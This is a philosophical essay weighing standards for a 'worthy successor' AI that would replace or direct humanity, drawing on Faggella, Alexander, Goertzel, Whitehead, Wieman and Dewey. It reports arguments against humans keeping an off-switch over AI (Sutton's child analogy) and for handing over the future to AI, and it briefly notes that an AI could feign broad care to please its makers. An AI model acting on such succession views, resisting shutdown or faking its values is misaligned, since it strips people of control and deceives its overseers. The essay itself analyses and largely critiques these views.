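# Open-Ended Expansion of Powers and Values as a Standard for Humanity's Successor

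## The question of a worthy successor to humanity

Succession by AI means that artificial minds replace humanity in deciding the future of life, on Earth and perhaps far beyond it. Most people find the prospect repugnant, but a small group of technologists and philosophers holds that it could be good if the AI were of the right sort. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher and podcaster, supplied the term "worthy successor" for such an AI. His definition, which Sutner quotes in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, describes an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value". A worthy successor is an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life.

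The word "subsequently" makes moral value follow from capability. Many people would accept that an AI could be far more capable than they are but deny that it would be worth more. So anyone who calls a successor worthy needs a standard of worth. One possible standard is the fixed-goods criterion, under which we list goods in advance, such as happiness or knowledge, and judge a successor by how much of them it realises. Under the rival expansion criterion, a successor is worthy only if it keeps enlarging the range of powers and values that can exist.

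### The debate over succession

The best-known episode in the debate took place at Elon Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, when Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk answered that he was pro-human. Page thought digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to a recollection by the physicist Max Tegmark in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. Musk has since softened, and now describes the spread of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to the stars as a success for a "biological bootloader", as the writer Ruxandra Teslo notes in *Handing over humanity* (2026). A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software, and here it stands for humanity.

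Richard Sutton, who received computer science's highest prize, the Turing Award, in 2025, compares AIs to children. In an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he says parents do not want a button that turns off a child who does the wrong thing. He also sees nothing sacred in human DNA. The comparison is a decent argument against wanting total control over AI, but a much weaker one for human extinction, since parents who give up control of their grown children do not agree to be killed by them.

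Faggella has brought together people who share this view. In June 2025 he hosted company founders and philosophers in a $30 million San Francisco mansion to discuss the "posthuman transition". According to Futurism's *Perchance to Dream*, he did so because he believes the big laboratories know AI is likely to end humanity and have incentives not to talk about it. An invitation-only symposium followed in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that it drew staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that shape US policy on AI. Faggella asked them to consider that humanity carries a flame of consciousness and may not be its best carrier. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella replied that this was probably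 the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

It is hard to say how many people think like this. Vox's reporter considers the view, usually called successionism, influential and no longer fringe, while Teslo considers it neither popular nor common. Vox's evidence is largely a guest list, which is a poor guide to what the guests believe, since it includes Carson. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote.

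Part of the disagreement comes from the label, which covers several different futures. The philosopher Émile Torres, in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), separates people who would build new AIs to displace humanity from people who would transform themselves into posthumans, for instance by uploading their minds. Some in the second group strongly object to the first. Torres also separates the view that humanity should give way to its successors from the view that old-style humans should live on beside them. Torres argues that coexistence would not last, because humans would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources that the posthumans could put to other purposes. This prediction would be false if the successors cared about humans.

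In a "handover", humanity survives in comfort and an AI directs its future. This also counts as succession as defined above, because the definition concerns who determines the future and does not require humanity to die out. Handover has much more support than extinction. Teslo puts it at 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community, a figure that Williams repeats in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), adding that the general public dislikes the idea intensely. Williams does not accept the recent statement by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that he opposes handover. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), finds the statement consistent with what Amodei has said before, but objects that the companies reject handover and have no better plan. The only better alternative he knows of is to refrain from building superintelligent AI. The computer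 scientist David Duvenaud similarly said in 2025, in Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible course of events in which human interests still count once AI matches people in every area.

Critics reject succession on several grounds. Teslo asks what democracy would mean under succession, and where most of humanity is supposed to have consented to it. *Why I am not a successionist* rejects a successor even if it would produce more total good than humanity's own descendants, but allows that building a worthy AI successor would be worth trying if extinction were nearly inevitable. Faggella argues for a successor both as a fallback and as a first choice. He told Sutner's podcast that humanity would most likely fade out not long after the arrival of human-level AI, and hoped for "a nice way of bowing out".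 People who accept that forecast can want a worthy successor without thinking it better than a human future. To persuade those who doubt it, he needs to explain why the successor would be better.

Futurism finds a contradiction in the successionists' position because they treat humanity as expendable yet give conscious, intelligent beings an important place in the universe. But a person can consistently hold that consciousness matters and that the species carrying it does not, which is more or less what Faggella told his audience in New York. More awkwardly for successionists, *The Memetics of AI Successionism* attributes the appeal of such ideas to the pain of thinking about AI's risks, which a story of heroic or inevitable replacement relieves. That could explain why people come to believe in succession, but it has no bearing on whether they are right.

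### Final value, instrumental value and valuers

Comparing standards of worth requires a few terms from the philosophy of value. A thing has final value if it is good for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is good because of what it leads to. Money has only instrumental value, pleasure is the usual example of final value, and knowledge, on many views, has both. A valuer is a being that can care about things or consider them good. Presumably a dog is a valuer and a thermostat is not, but for many possible AIs nobody knows.

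When successionists say that a more valuable species should take humanity's place, a common reply is to ask to whom it is more valuable. Vox's reporter argues that value is "always value to someone" and that humans are valuable to humans. If so, an AI that cared about things would also be a someone, and what was good to it would count as value on the same terms. The reply rules out appeals to value that is independent of any valuer, but giving human valuers more weight than others requires a further argument, perhaps about loyalty to one's own kind.

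### A list of goods and an expanding range

Scott Alexander gives a good example of a fixed list in *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), which takes up the quarrel between Page and Musk. He found that he could side with either man, depending on which future he imagined. In his optimistic story, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, build monuments to great robots of the past and make art that people today might understand no better than a caveman would understand *Ulysses*. In the pessimistic story, a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of a machine with one pointless goal, kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It has no consciousness, makes no art and does only the science that helps it make paperclips.

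Alexander lists what the first story has and the second lacks: consciousness, individuality (many distinct minds rather than one hive mind), and art, science, philosophy and curiosity. He does not expect these to arise by default. Some science would survive, because studying physics is useful for almost any goal a machine might have. Music might not, since it seems to be a by-product of other features of the human brain, and only a small subset of the useful ways of processing information might be conscious.

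Alexander does not treat the list as sufficient, either. He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth. The aliens are advanced and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams of their own, but he bets that even Page would want humanity to fight them off. He explains that rights to life, liberty and property come first, so he would be most willing to accept an AI successor that did not take over by force. This condition concerns how a successor comes to power, not what it should do with the future, so it could be added to any standard of worth, including the expansion criterion. Teslo reports that Alexander has more recently written that if people were convinced a godlike AI was fully aligned, meaning that it had the values they intended, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's, which means relying on the AI's character instead of the list.

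Fixed lists still leave room for novelty. The art in Alexander's optimistic story is art that nobody has imagined, but it counts in the successor's favour because it is art. An entirely new sort of good that fell under no heading on the list would count for nothing. Under the expansion criterion, a successor is worthy because new sorts of value and power keep arising. A successor might fill the galaxy with distinct, conscious, curious minds who compose music and do physics, but never add another kind of pursuit after its first thousand years. It would do very well by Alexander's list for as long as it lasted, but the expansion criterion would no longer count it as worthy after those thousand years.

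The guests on Faggella's podcast divide roughly along this line, to judge by how he presents them. *Joscha Bach*, the sixth episode in a series on worthy successors that has since reached at least 26, describes the subject as the posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future". Among the later episodes listed in *The Trajectory*, the one with the astronomer Martin Rees is titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", which makes a single fixed good, consciousness, the test. Judging by its title, the episode with the economist Robin Hanson is about the need for a successor to be adaptive. In *Brian Thomas Swimme*, the cosmologist asks how humans might take part in a universe of "continual becoming", which is much closer to expansion.

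People can also hold the expansion criterion for different reasons. One person might think that a growing range of values has final value. Another might think that nobody yet knows which goods matter most, and that a wide range keeps the better ones available. The second reason appeals to option value, the value of being able to choose later, when more is known. On this view expansion has only instrumental value, and it would lose that value once someone discovered which goods were best.

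### What is supposed to expand

Faggella calls what he holds morally worthy *potentia*. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), David Shapiro somewhat tentatively takes the term to mean "the spark of life". On Sutner's podcast, Faggella spoke of an intelligence with the power to populate galaxies and maybe escape into other dimensions. In New York, according to Vox, he spoke instead of bliss and of forms of moral value beyond human dreams. If a successor is to enlarge the "capacity to value", it helps to know which of three things that phrase means.

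Expanding values could mean adding new kinds of beings that value things. The first such beings were animals that felt pain and pleasure, and a successor would add more kinds by creating minds that care about things in a way no earlier mind did.

An expansion of values could mean that there are more things to value, which can happen without any change in the beings who value them. For example, the invention of chess made it possible to love a well-played game of chess, but the people who invented it were the same kind of beings as their grandparents.

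Or it could mean more powers to act. Vox mentions magnetic implants that would give a person a sixth sense. Someone with such an implant can do something new, but won't necessarily come to care about anything new.

Alexander's paperclip maximiser shows how much these readings can differ. It keeps improving its technology, so its powers grow for as long as there is anything left to learn. But it never comes to care about anything except paperclips, and if it isn't conscious, it may not be a valuer at all. If the expansion criterion is about powers alone, the maximiser could satisfy it for a very long time. A successor might also fail in the opposite way, by making ever more kinds of mind that care about ever more things but can't act on any of those concerns.

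### Size, rate and limit

"Keep expanding" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the range is large, that it grows fast, or that it has no upper limit. Suppose we could count kinds of value, though it is unclear, for example, whether chess and draughts are one kind or two. Over a century, successor A goes from 10 kinds to 11, while successor B stays at 1,000. B is better by a standard of size, with about ninety times as many kinds, but A is better by a standard of growth, because it grew by a tenth and B did not grow.

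Both verdicts have problems. If size is enough, B never has to do anything new again, and the word "keep" in the criterion has no effect. If growth is enough, B could overtake A by destroying 990 of its own kinds of value and then restoring two a century. A standard of growth therefore needs a rule about losses, such as not counting restored kinds of value as growth.

A single century also cannot show whether a range has a limit. Suppose A keeps adding one kind per century forever, and consider two more successors, C and D. C starts with 10 kinds and adds one after a century, another two centuries later, and another four centuries after that, with the wait doubling each time. D also starts with 10, doubles its range every century for nine centuries, and then stops.

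| Successor | Kinds after ten centuries | Average growth per century | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | none |
| B | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| C | 13 | 0.3 | none |
| D | 5,120 | 511 | 5,120 |

D leads on size and growth but has stopped expanding, while A and C will eventually pass any given number. This makes a practical difference for A, which overtakes B after 991 centuries and D after 5,111. C has added *k* kinds after 2^*k* − 1 centuries, so it draws level with D only after 2^5,110 − 1 centuries, a number with more than 1,500 digits. Someone who cared only about the absence of a ceiling would still have to rank C above D.

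## What recent proposals want a successor to expand

Writers on AI, philosophy and biology have suggested several things a successor should expand, from its powers to its sympathies. Some of them were describing intelligence in general, not who should replace humanity, so their ideas need an extra premise before they can serve as standards of worth. Faggella's idea does not, because he meant it as one.

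### Faggella's potentia and the flame of life

Faggella subtitles his essay on potentia "The Morally Worthy 'Stuff'". Potentia is Latin for power, and Spinoza used it for the power by which a thing exists and acts. If potentia is what has moral worth, a being matters because of its potentia, not its species. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* quotes Faggella putting this more bluntly, saying that moral value will not remain with "opposable thumbs" until the heat death of the universe. Calling potentia "stuff" also suggests that a being can have more or less of it. If humans outrank mice because they have more potentia, then something with far more would outrank humans. A critic can reject this argument by saying that humans outrank mice for some other reason, or that they don't outrank them at all.

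Faggella repeatedly describes a worthy successor as having two traits. It is conscious, as in his New York talk about a flame of consciousness, and it gains powers that no earlier life had, as in his remarks about galaxies and other dimensions. Requiring both traits excludes an unconscious paperclip maximiser, however advanced its technology, and a race of contented minds who never learn to do anything new. Such minds would resemble the lotus-eaters of the *Odyssey*, who ate a fruit and lost the wish to go home. Faggella names them in the title of his essay "Lotus Eaters vs World Eaters".

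An AI that remained a human tool forever would also fall short. Faggella wrote that his San Francisco event was not about "AGI that eternally serves as a tool for humanity", according to the WIRED report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) But he doesn't welcome every replacement for humanity. His conversation with the journalist Robert Wright, *AI After Us* (2026), includes a segment on succession scenarios to avoid.

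The image of a flame allows life to outlast any particular carrier, like a torch passed between runners. Whether humanity can safely pass it on depends on what the flame is, and Faggella's account of that has changed. In New York he described it as consciousness. In his 2026 interview series, "Stewarding the Flame", he asks what flame life has that non-life lacks. Life and consciousness might not always occur together, since a bacterium is alive but perhaps feels nothing, and an AI might feel something without being alive. That January, the philosopher Susan Schneider had discussed with Faggella why people shouldn't equate the two.

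The guests on the new series disagree about the flame, and their answers affect whether an AI could carry it. Stuart Kauffman, a complexity theorist, told Faggella that more sophisticated computation will not make an AI alive, because living things build themselves out of matter while computers only move symbols around. He tentatively defines life as "catalytic and constraint closure". Roughly, the molecules in a cell speed up the reactions that make one another, and structures such as its membrane channel energy into work that rebuilds them. No data centre does this, since people have to make its chips. So on Kauffman's account, today's AI could not carry the flame, however clever it became. A robot that built itself might, and he thinks real caution may be warranted with such machines.

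Kauffman also argues that evolution produces possibilities that nobody could have listed in advance. This gives some support to the expansion criterion, provided that some of those possibilities are good, because a list of goods drawn up today would probably omit them. But others may be harmful, such as new diseases.

Connor Glass, whose company makes implants that connect to the body's peripheral nerves, said in the following episode that AI already meets his definition of life. He expects the next stage to be cyborgs rather than pure robots, because he thinks biological evolution has effectively reached its limit. He still describes himself as "team human", and on his view humans could avoid giving way to a successor by changing themselves.

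The biologist Eörs Szathmáry, who helped develop the theory of major transitions in evolution, raises a more serious difficulty. In these transitions, life reorganises itself at a higher level, as when single cells joined to form bodies. He thinks AI may be close to such a transition, and that the danger lies in its evolvability, or capacity to evolve, rather than in superintelligence or consciousness. A successor that kept gaining new kinds of power would presumably have to be evolvable, and if Szathmáry is right, this would be what made it most dangerous to the people who built it.

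### Sandberg and the diversity of values

Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist at the Mimir Center for Long-Term Futures Research, appeared early in the Worthy Successor series, in Faggella's *Blooming the Space of Intelligence and Value*. The title names two things to enlarge. A "space" here is a set of possibilities. Actual minds can come to occupy more of the space of possible minds, though in one sense the space itself can't grow, since it already contains every mind there could be. The same is true of values.

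A concern for value diversity adds a condition about how evenly values are spread. In a civilisation with ten value systems, where 91 per cent of the inhabitants hold one and 1 per cent hold each of the others, two inhabitants picked at random will share a value system about 83 per cent of the time. If all ten systems had equal shares, the figure would be 10 per cent. So a successor could add new value systems and still fail by the standard of diversity, if one system came to dominate.

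Sandberg has long defended "morphological freedom", the right to change one's own body as one likes. This might increase diversity, since people who used the right would presumably become less alike. But they might all choose the same improvements, so anyone who wants diversity for its own sake can't rely on freedom alone. The goal of diversity also needs some limit on which value systems count, because inventing a cruel one increases diversity too.

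### Weinbaum and Veitas on open-ended intelligence

In his March 2026 interview with Faggella, independent researcher David (Weaver) Weinbaum proposed that intelligence should expand the space of possible goals and values, not merely optimise for goals set beforehand. He and Viktoras Veitas had developed the underlying theory in *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015).

Weinbaum and Veitas were reacting to a standard picture of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had made precise. This picture takes the agent and its goals as given. Weinbaum and Veitas ask how agents with goals come to exist at all. Their answer uses the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon's idea of individuation, the process by which an individual comes into being. Simondon's favourite example was a crystal. A seed dropped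 into a supersaturated solution starts the crystal growing, and each layer sets the conditions for the next.

Minds develop in a somewhat similar way. An infant learns to pick out faces and objects, finds that it wants some of them, and then notices new things because of what it wants, all without starting from a list of problems to solve. Weinbaum and Veitas generalise this process to networks of interacting elements. When the elements begin to coordinate, they can form a larger agent with concerns that none of them had separately, and that agent can become an element in something larger still. Coordination therefore expands the range of goals. A system that kept getting better at pursuing a goal it could never revise would not be intelligent in this open-ended sense, even if it outperformed everyone at everything.

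Open-ended intelligence is a theory of what intelligence is, and it doesn't follow that more intelligence is better. A criminal gang, for example, also forms when strangers coordinate and acquire aims that none of them had before. Using the theory as a standard for a successor requires the further assumption that the new goals will be good, at least on balance. The title of Weinbaum's interview, "Designing Intelligence for Freedom and Care", suggests that he would want more than novelty.

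### Goertzel's joy, growth and choice

In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who popularised the phrase "artificial general intelligence", bases his version of Cosmism on joy, growth and choice. Cosmism is a family of views, with roots in nineteenth-century Russia, that humanity should transform itself and spread through the universe. Goertzel thinks of minds as systems of patterns, so by growth he means new patterns forming.

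Joy and choice limit what growth can justify. A future that became steadily more complex while its inhabitants were miserable would fail for lack of joy, and one that forced people to become posthuman would violate choice. Growth, in turn, is a reason not to settle for permanent bliss.

The values can conflict. Suppose a town of a thousand people wants to go on living as it does now, but its land could support a million minds of new kinds. Choice favours leaving the town alone, growth favours the new minds, and joy could favour either, depending on how happy everyone would be. A successor guided by the manifesto would need a way to weigh these values against each other.

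Goertzel's list of joy, growth and choice is also fixed, and growth is one item on it. So people can care a great deal about expansion without accepting the expansion criterion. If a successor stopped growing, enough joy and choice might make up for it on Goertzel's list, but nothing could under the expansion criterion.

### Care as a growing capacity

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), by Thomas Doctor, Olaf Witkowski, Elizaveta Solomonova, Bill Duane and Michael Levin, is about growth in what a being can care about. Levin, a biologist, also gave the first interview in Faggella's "Stewarding the Flame" series. He and his colleagues define care as concern for relieving stress, and stress as roughly the gap between how things are and how a being needs them to be. This definition is broad enough to apply to a single cell.

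Recent proposals describe how far care reaches using the light cone, an idea from physics. The light cone of an event contains the places and times that light from it could reach, and those from which light could reach it. A being's "cognitive light cone" marks how far away in space and time its goals can lie. A bacterium pursues nearby sugar over a span of minutes. A dog cares about its home and the people in it, but can't care about what will happen in the next town next month. A human can worry about the climate two centuries from now.

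"Biology, Buddhism, and AI: Care as the Driver of Intelligence" argues that care drives intelligence because a being that takes on the troubles of others has to understand more in order to relieve them. The paper proposes the bodhisattva's vow, a Buddhist promise to seek awakening for the sake of all sentient life, as a practical design principle for AI. Because the vow covers everyone, a being that took it seriously would have a reason to keep learning for as long as anyone was in trouble. A being would fall short of the vow if it cared only about itself or its own kind.

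The size of a light cone is a poor measure by itself. A paperclip maximiser with plans for the whole galaxy over the next billion years would have an enormous light cone, but it would fail by the standard of the vow because it has no concern for anyone else's stress. The growth that counts is coming to care about the troubles of more beings, which is much narrower than extending the reach of one's plans.

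### Aaronson on developing human values

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes a more conservative position, summed up in the title of his interview with Faggella, "AGI That Evolves Our Values Without Replacing Them". On this view, a successor would expand the values humans already have. Aaronson's essay *Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?* (2023) suggests one way that could happen. He finds it odd to imagine a machine that masters moral philosophy to deceive people but never uses it to question its own goal. An AI that learned human values and reasoned about them might improve them, much as people have.

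Failure would mean replacing human values instead of developing them, but it is hard to say when development becomes replacement. Most people now regard the abolition of slavery as an improvement in human values, while many slaveholders would have called it the destruction of theirs. One test is whether people who hold the old values would accept the new ones after thinking about them, but this allows almost any change if it is applied one step at a time. If each generation changes a different hundredth of the original values and approves of its own change, none of the original values are left after a hundred generations, though nobody has approved the whole change.

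Aaronson's position could instead require that the first generation would approve of the final result if they understood it. This requirement is much stricter, and might rule out changes that later generations would be right to welcome.

### Comparing the proposals

The proposals differ on consciousness, the survival of human values, and whether growth is the aim or a sign of something else. The table gives the answers that follow most naturally from each proposal.

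| Proposal | What grows | Consciousness required? | Human values must survive? | Place of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faggella | Potentia | Yes | No | Aim |
| Sandberg | Kinds of mind and value | Not for diversity alone | As some among many | Aim |
| Weinbaum and Veitas | Goals and values | No | No | What intelligence consists of |
| Goertzel | Patterns, with joy and choice | Yes, for joy | Only if people choose to keep them | One aim of three |
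| Doctor and colleagues | Range of care | Not for care in their broad sense | No, but compassion must | Sign of care |
| Aaronson | Human values | Not for continuity alone | Yes, in developed form | Good if it continues our values |

Requiring consciousness could exclude digital successors. The philosopher David Pearce told Faggella in September 2026 that a digital mind is an oxymoron. He thinks animal nervous systems are special because of phenomenal binding, which joins many scraps of experience into one mind's experience. If he is right that computers can't do this, no digital AI could be worthy by Faggella's standard. A digital AI could still have open-ended intelligence, which Weinbaum and Veitas define by how a system organises itself. The consciousness requirement is less of a problem for Goertzel than the table suggests, because he is a panpsychist and thinks everything has some degree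 of awareness.

Faggella and Aaronson are furthest apart on human values. Richard Sutton is closer to Faggella. According to Landymore, Sutton thinks that humans are the most interesting part of the universe right now but may not always be, and that it would be OK for them to give way if they were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. This assumes that "best" still means something once humans are gone. The physicist Stephen Wolfram doubted this in his interview with Faggella, saying that concepts such as goodness and moral progress may not extend beyond the present human context. If he is right, the further a successor's values move from ours, the less sense it makes to call the change an improvement. This problem would affect Aaronson's proposal least, because it keeps the successor's values connected to ours.

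Whether growth is the aim or a sign of something else affects how we could judge a successor. Faggella treats the growth of potentia as good in itself, somewhat as Whitehead and Dewey treated creativity and growth. For Doctor and colleagues, a widening range of concern is a sign that a being cares. Davidad, an AI safety researcher, holds that expanding intelligence and power matters only to the extent that wisdom expands too. Signs can mislead, since an AI that knew its makers were looking for broad concern could claim to care about everything.

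Expansion can also stop for a good reason. A successor that already cared about every being and everything that matters to them could not widen its concern unless new beings or new concerns arose. It would then stop being worthy by the expansion criterion, even though it would be at its best by the standard of the bodhisattva's vow.

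## Creativity and growth as ultimate ends in earlier philosophy

The idea that growth or creativity matters more than anything it produces is much older than the debate over AI. In the first half of the twentieth century, several philosophers and theologians built whole systems around creativity or growth, and they faced many of the difficulties that defenders of the expansion criterion face now.

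### Whitehead's creativity

Alfred North Whitehead was an English mathematician who turned to philosophy late in life. In *Process and Reality* (1929), he proposed that the world consists of events, not of lasting things. On this view, a rock is a long series of very short events, each of which inherits most of its character from the ones before. Whitehead called the way new events come about "creativity".

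When someone listens to a tune, each moment of hearing has a past, which includes the notes so far, the hum of the room and the listener's mood. The new moment takes these up and combines them into a single experience, in which some stand out and others stay faint. Whitehead called this step concrescence, or growing together. Once the experience is complete it is over, but it joins the past events that the next moment has to take up. If there were a thousand events before, there are now 1,001. Whitehead sums this up in a passage that the *Contextual Index* to the book reproduces: "the many become one, and are increased by one".

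Whitehead's creativity sounds like expansion, and he called it the principle of novelty, but it would make a poor standard of worth because everything would meet it. Writing a symphony adds new events to the world, but so does a dull afternoon or an hour of torture. A paperclip maximiser would keep adding new events too, for as long as it ran.

Whitehead didn't say that creativity was good, either. He wrote that it has no character of its own, like Aristotle's matter, because any character would be narrower than creativity itself. If so, goodness can't be part of its character. Whitehead Research's *The Mystery of Creativity* cites his warning that creativity is not "an external agency with its own ulterior purposes". In his system, value lies in what particular events achieve, which he calls their satisfaction, and some satisfactions are more intense than others. Whitehead's God urges the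 world towards novelty for the sake of this intensity. Whitehead calls order and novelty "but the instruments" of God's aim, and says that God doesn't mind whether an event is old or new.

Novelty has instrumental value for Whitehead, which puts him further from Faggella's potentia than the word "creativity" suggests. Getting from his metaphysics to the expansion criterion requires a further premise, such as that a growing range of events always brings more intensity or beauty. Whitehead thought novelty often helps, because contrast makes an experience more intense. But he also thought disorder weakens experience, so beyond some point more novelty would presumably make things worse. Intensity can't be all there is to value, or intense pain would be as good as intense joy. In later work he tied value to beauty, which requires the contrasting parts of an experience to fit together.

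Whitehead never wrote a book on ethics, but Henning (2005), in *The Ethics of Creativity*, builds an ethics from Whitehead's metaphysics. Its central duty, the "obligation of beauty", is to bring about as much beauty, value and importance as each situation allows. This duty extends well beyond people. Henning had argued in his dissertation, *A genuine ethical universe*, that everything that exists has value, so ethics must cover how we treat everything.

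In a review of Henning's *The Ethics of Creativity*, which he found "interesting but flawed", John Lango traces the word "creativity" to the most basic category in Whitehead's system. The title is a little misleading, though, because Henning's duty is to create beauty, not simply to create. A developer who followed it would have no reason to replace an old meadow with a new kind of building if the meadow was more beautiful. A successor that followed it would innovate only while innovation added beauty, and would be right to repeat any arrangement it couldn't improve. Henning's premise that everything has value also doesn't settle how much value each thing has, which someone choosing between a reef and a harbour needs to know.

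### Creative good and created goods

Henry Nelson Wieman, an American theologian, said that creativity was the only absolute good. He began as an enthusiast for Whitehead, but according to *Added on Like Dome and Spire*, he gradually lost interest in creativity as a feature of the cosmos and concentrated on creativity in human life, which people can assist. Martin Luther King Jr.'s doctoral dissertation is a clear guide to Wieman's views and compares him with the theologian Paul Tillich.

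Wieman uses "created goods" for the things people ordinarily value, such as friendships, cathedrals and scientific theories. Some have final value and others only instrumental value. Creative good is the process that produces all of them, and Wieman identifies it with God. *A Comparison of the Conceptions of God* (King, 1955) explains that this God is a process within nature, not a being outside it. The process has four parts. A person picks up new meanings from other people and joins them to what she already knows, largely without intending to. She then sees more in the world, and she understands the people she learned from more deeply. Wieman's example is the disciples of Jesus, who came to see through one another's eyes.

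Wieman thought people must absorb new things, not merely encounter them. He complained that radio and newspapers send countless meanings through people's minds without changing them. He thought people often need solitude to absorb what they have learned, because a constant stream of impressions interferes. So a successor that produced novelties faster than anyone could absorb them would do badly by his standard.

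Wieman's view is nevertheless the closest precedent for the expansion criterion. He held that a created good, such as a custom, can be good in one age and harmful in the next, but that the creative process is good in all circumstances. He considered its worth infinite, so no amount of past good could make up for blocking it, and he thought the great human error was to cling to some created good instead. According to EBSCO's summary of *The Source of Human Good*, Wieman's main book, the process must destroy values that have become too rigid so that better ones can arise. This is very close to the case against a fixed list of goods.

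Wieman also wrote that we can trust the process even when it makes us love what we now hate. Whether we can depends on what he means by "creative good". If it means whatever process produces good, it is trustworthy by definition, but we still have to find out which processes do so. If it means any process with the four parts, the claim is doubtful. Recruits to a violent sect also pick up new meanings from one another, join them to old grievances, see the world differently and feel closer together. Wieman could reply that the sect turns against outsiders, whereas the disciples, as King tells it, grew closer to all other people too. That reply is decent, but it implies that widening sympathy is what makes the process good, and sympathy could go on a fixed list of values.

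The claim of infinite worth has a different problem. If the creative process matters because of the goods it creates, it has only instrumental value. A process that runs forever might create infinite good, which may be what Wieman meant. But that possibility would give a civilisation with one day left no reason to spend it creating new goods instead of enjoying the ones it had.

Wieman thought that people could only remove obstacles to the creative process and provide good conditions for it, as a gardener does for a tree. They could not do the creating themselves, because they build mechanisms by fitting parts together according to a plan, and the creative process produces structures that nobody could have intended beforehand. If he was right, nobody could design a successor's new values, and its makers could at most leave room for them to develop.

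### Dewey and the burglar

The American philosopher John Dewey held that growth is the only moral end, by which he meant the process of growing. The aim, for example, is to keep improving one's health, not to reach a fixed condition called health. He likewise judged people by the direction in which they were moving. Like other standards based on growth rather than size, his has the odd result of ranking a thief who has begun to reform above a saint who has begun to slip.

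Dewey applied the idea to schools, and critics objected that people can grow in bad directions. In *Experience & Education* (1938), Dewey illustrates the objection with a burglar, who may become very expert with practice. The objection seems to require us to specify the direction in which people should grow, but Dewey instead asks whether growing as a burglar helps or hinders growth in general, by opening up or closing off chances to grow in new directions. He leaves the answer to his readers, but evidently expects them to think that burglary closes off these chances. He also discusses the spoilt child, who learns to expect everyone to give in to his whims and so becomes unable to cope with anything that takes effort.

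In *Dewey and Peirce on Curriculum and the Three R's* (Emerson and Ayim, 1980), Goldwin Emerson finds this reply close to a tautology, because it amounts to saying that growth is good when it leads to more growth. The reply is circular if the second "growth" means good growth, since a step is then good if and only if it leads to another good step. Imagine a burglar whose every job prepares him for a harder one, without end. The rule holds if all his jobs are good growth, because each leads to another good one, but it also holds if none of them are, because none leads to a good one. So we can't use the rule to decide whether his jobs are good growth.

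If "growth" instead means any gain in ability or interest, good or bad, the reply is no longer circular, and it rules out some lives, such as that of a burglar who never develops new skills or interests. But it doesn't rule out the burglar Maryann Ayim imagines, who moves from petty theft to fraud, studies business and computing to become better at it, and uses the free time that crime gives her to read about Anselm's argument for the existence of God. She might also join a corporation of thieves that offers pensions and continuing education. Ayim adds that the same test would count against intellectual growth, because someone absorbed in study has less time to become a good pickpocket. Every kind of growth takes time from some other kind, so somebody has to decide which kinds matter.

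Emerson ends with a short defence of Dewey, pointing out that burglars depend on most other people being trusting and responsible. This suggests a better version of the reply, which counts everyone's growth, including the victims'. It would condemn most burglary, but not a gifted student's theft from an idle heir to pay for her education, if her growth exceeded his loss. The problem is worse for succession, because if a successor could grow far more than all of humanity, a standard of total growth would favour the successor in almost any conflict between them.

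Shortly before he discusses the burglar, Dewey appeals to something other than growth. He asks why we should prefer democracy to harsher arrangements, and answers that it gives more people a better quality of experience. If "better" just means "leading to more growth", his answer only appeals to growth again. If it means anything else, growth is not the only end. The second reading seems more natural, because he also speaks of people enjoying this experience.

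Hildreth (2011) offers another response in *What Good is Growth?*, arguing that Dewey meant to give citizens criteria for judging their schools and institutions themselves, so he didn't need to give them a list of ends. This works well enough for a school, because parents can object to what it does. It is less helpful for a successor, because humans would no longer be deciding. Ayim prefers the approach of Charles Peirce, another American pragmatist, who gave inquiry a fixed goal, truth. Pursuing truth requires people to change their minds whenever the evidence goes against them. A fixed good can therefore require permanent openness, so someone who judges a successor by a fixed list of goods can still want it to keep changing.

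### Evolution with and without a goal

The French philosopher Henri Bergson applied the idea of creativity to the whole of life. In *Creative Evolution* (1907) he argued that life began with a single impetus, which has since split into many diverging lines. He attributed any harmony among living things to this shared origin rather than to a shared goal. He thought life creates its direction as it proceeds, whereas a goal would require a model that already exists and only needs carrying out. We can describe life's path as though it had been leading somewhere, but only in hindsight.

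Bergson's main evidence for an original impetus in evolution was the eye. Scallops and vertebrates both have a retina and a lens, although their ancestors diverged long before either had such a complex eye. He thought it very unlikely that accidental variations would produce the same device twice, so he concluded that both lineages had kept some of the original impetus. Biologists now explain such resemblances without an impetus, mainly by natural selection and partly by shared genes. This does not refute his claim that evolution's future is unpredictable, which can be true without an impetus.

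But if evolution has no goal, it can't be getting closer to one, and looking back doesn't show that it has gone well. Whoever comes last can describe everything before them as leading to them. For example, a paperclip maximiser could describe everything in the history of life, from bacteria to steelworks, as preparation for paperclips.

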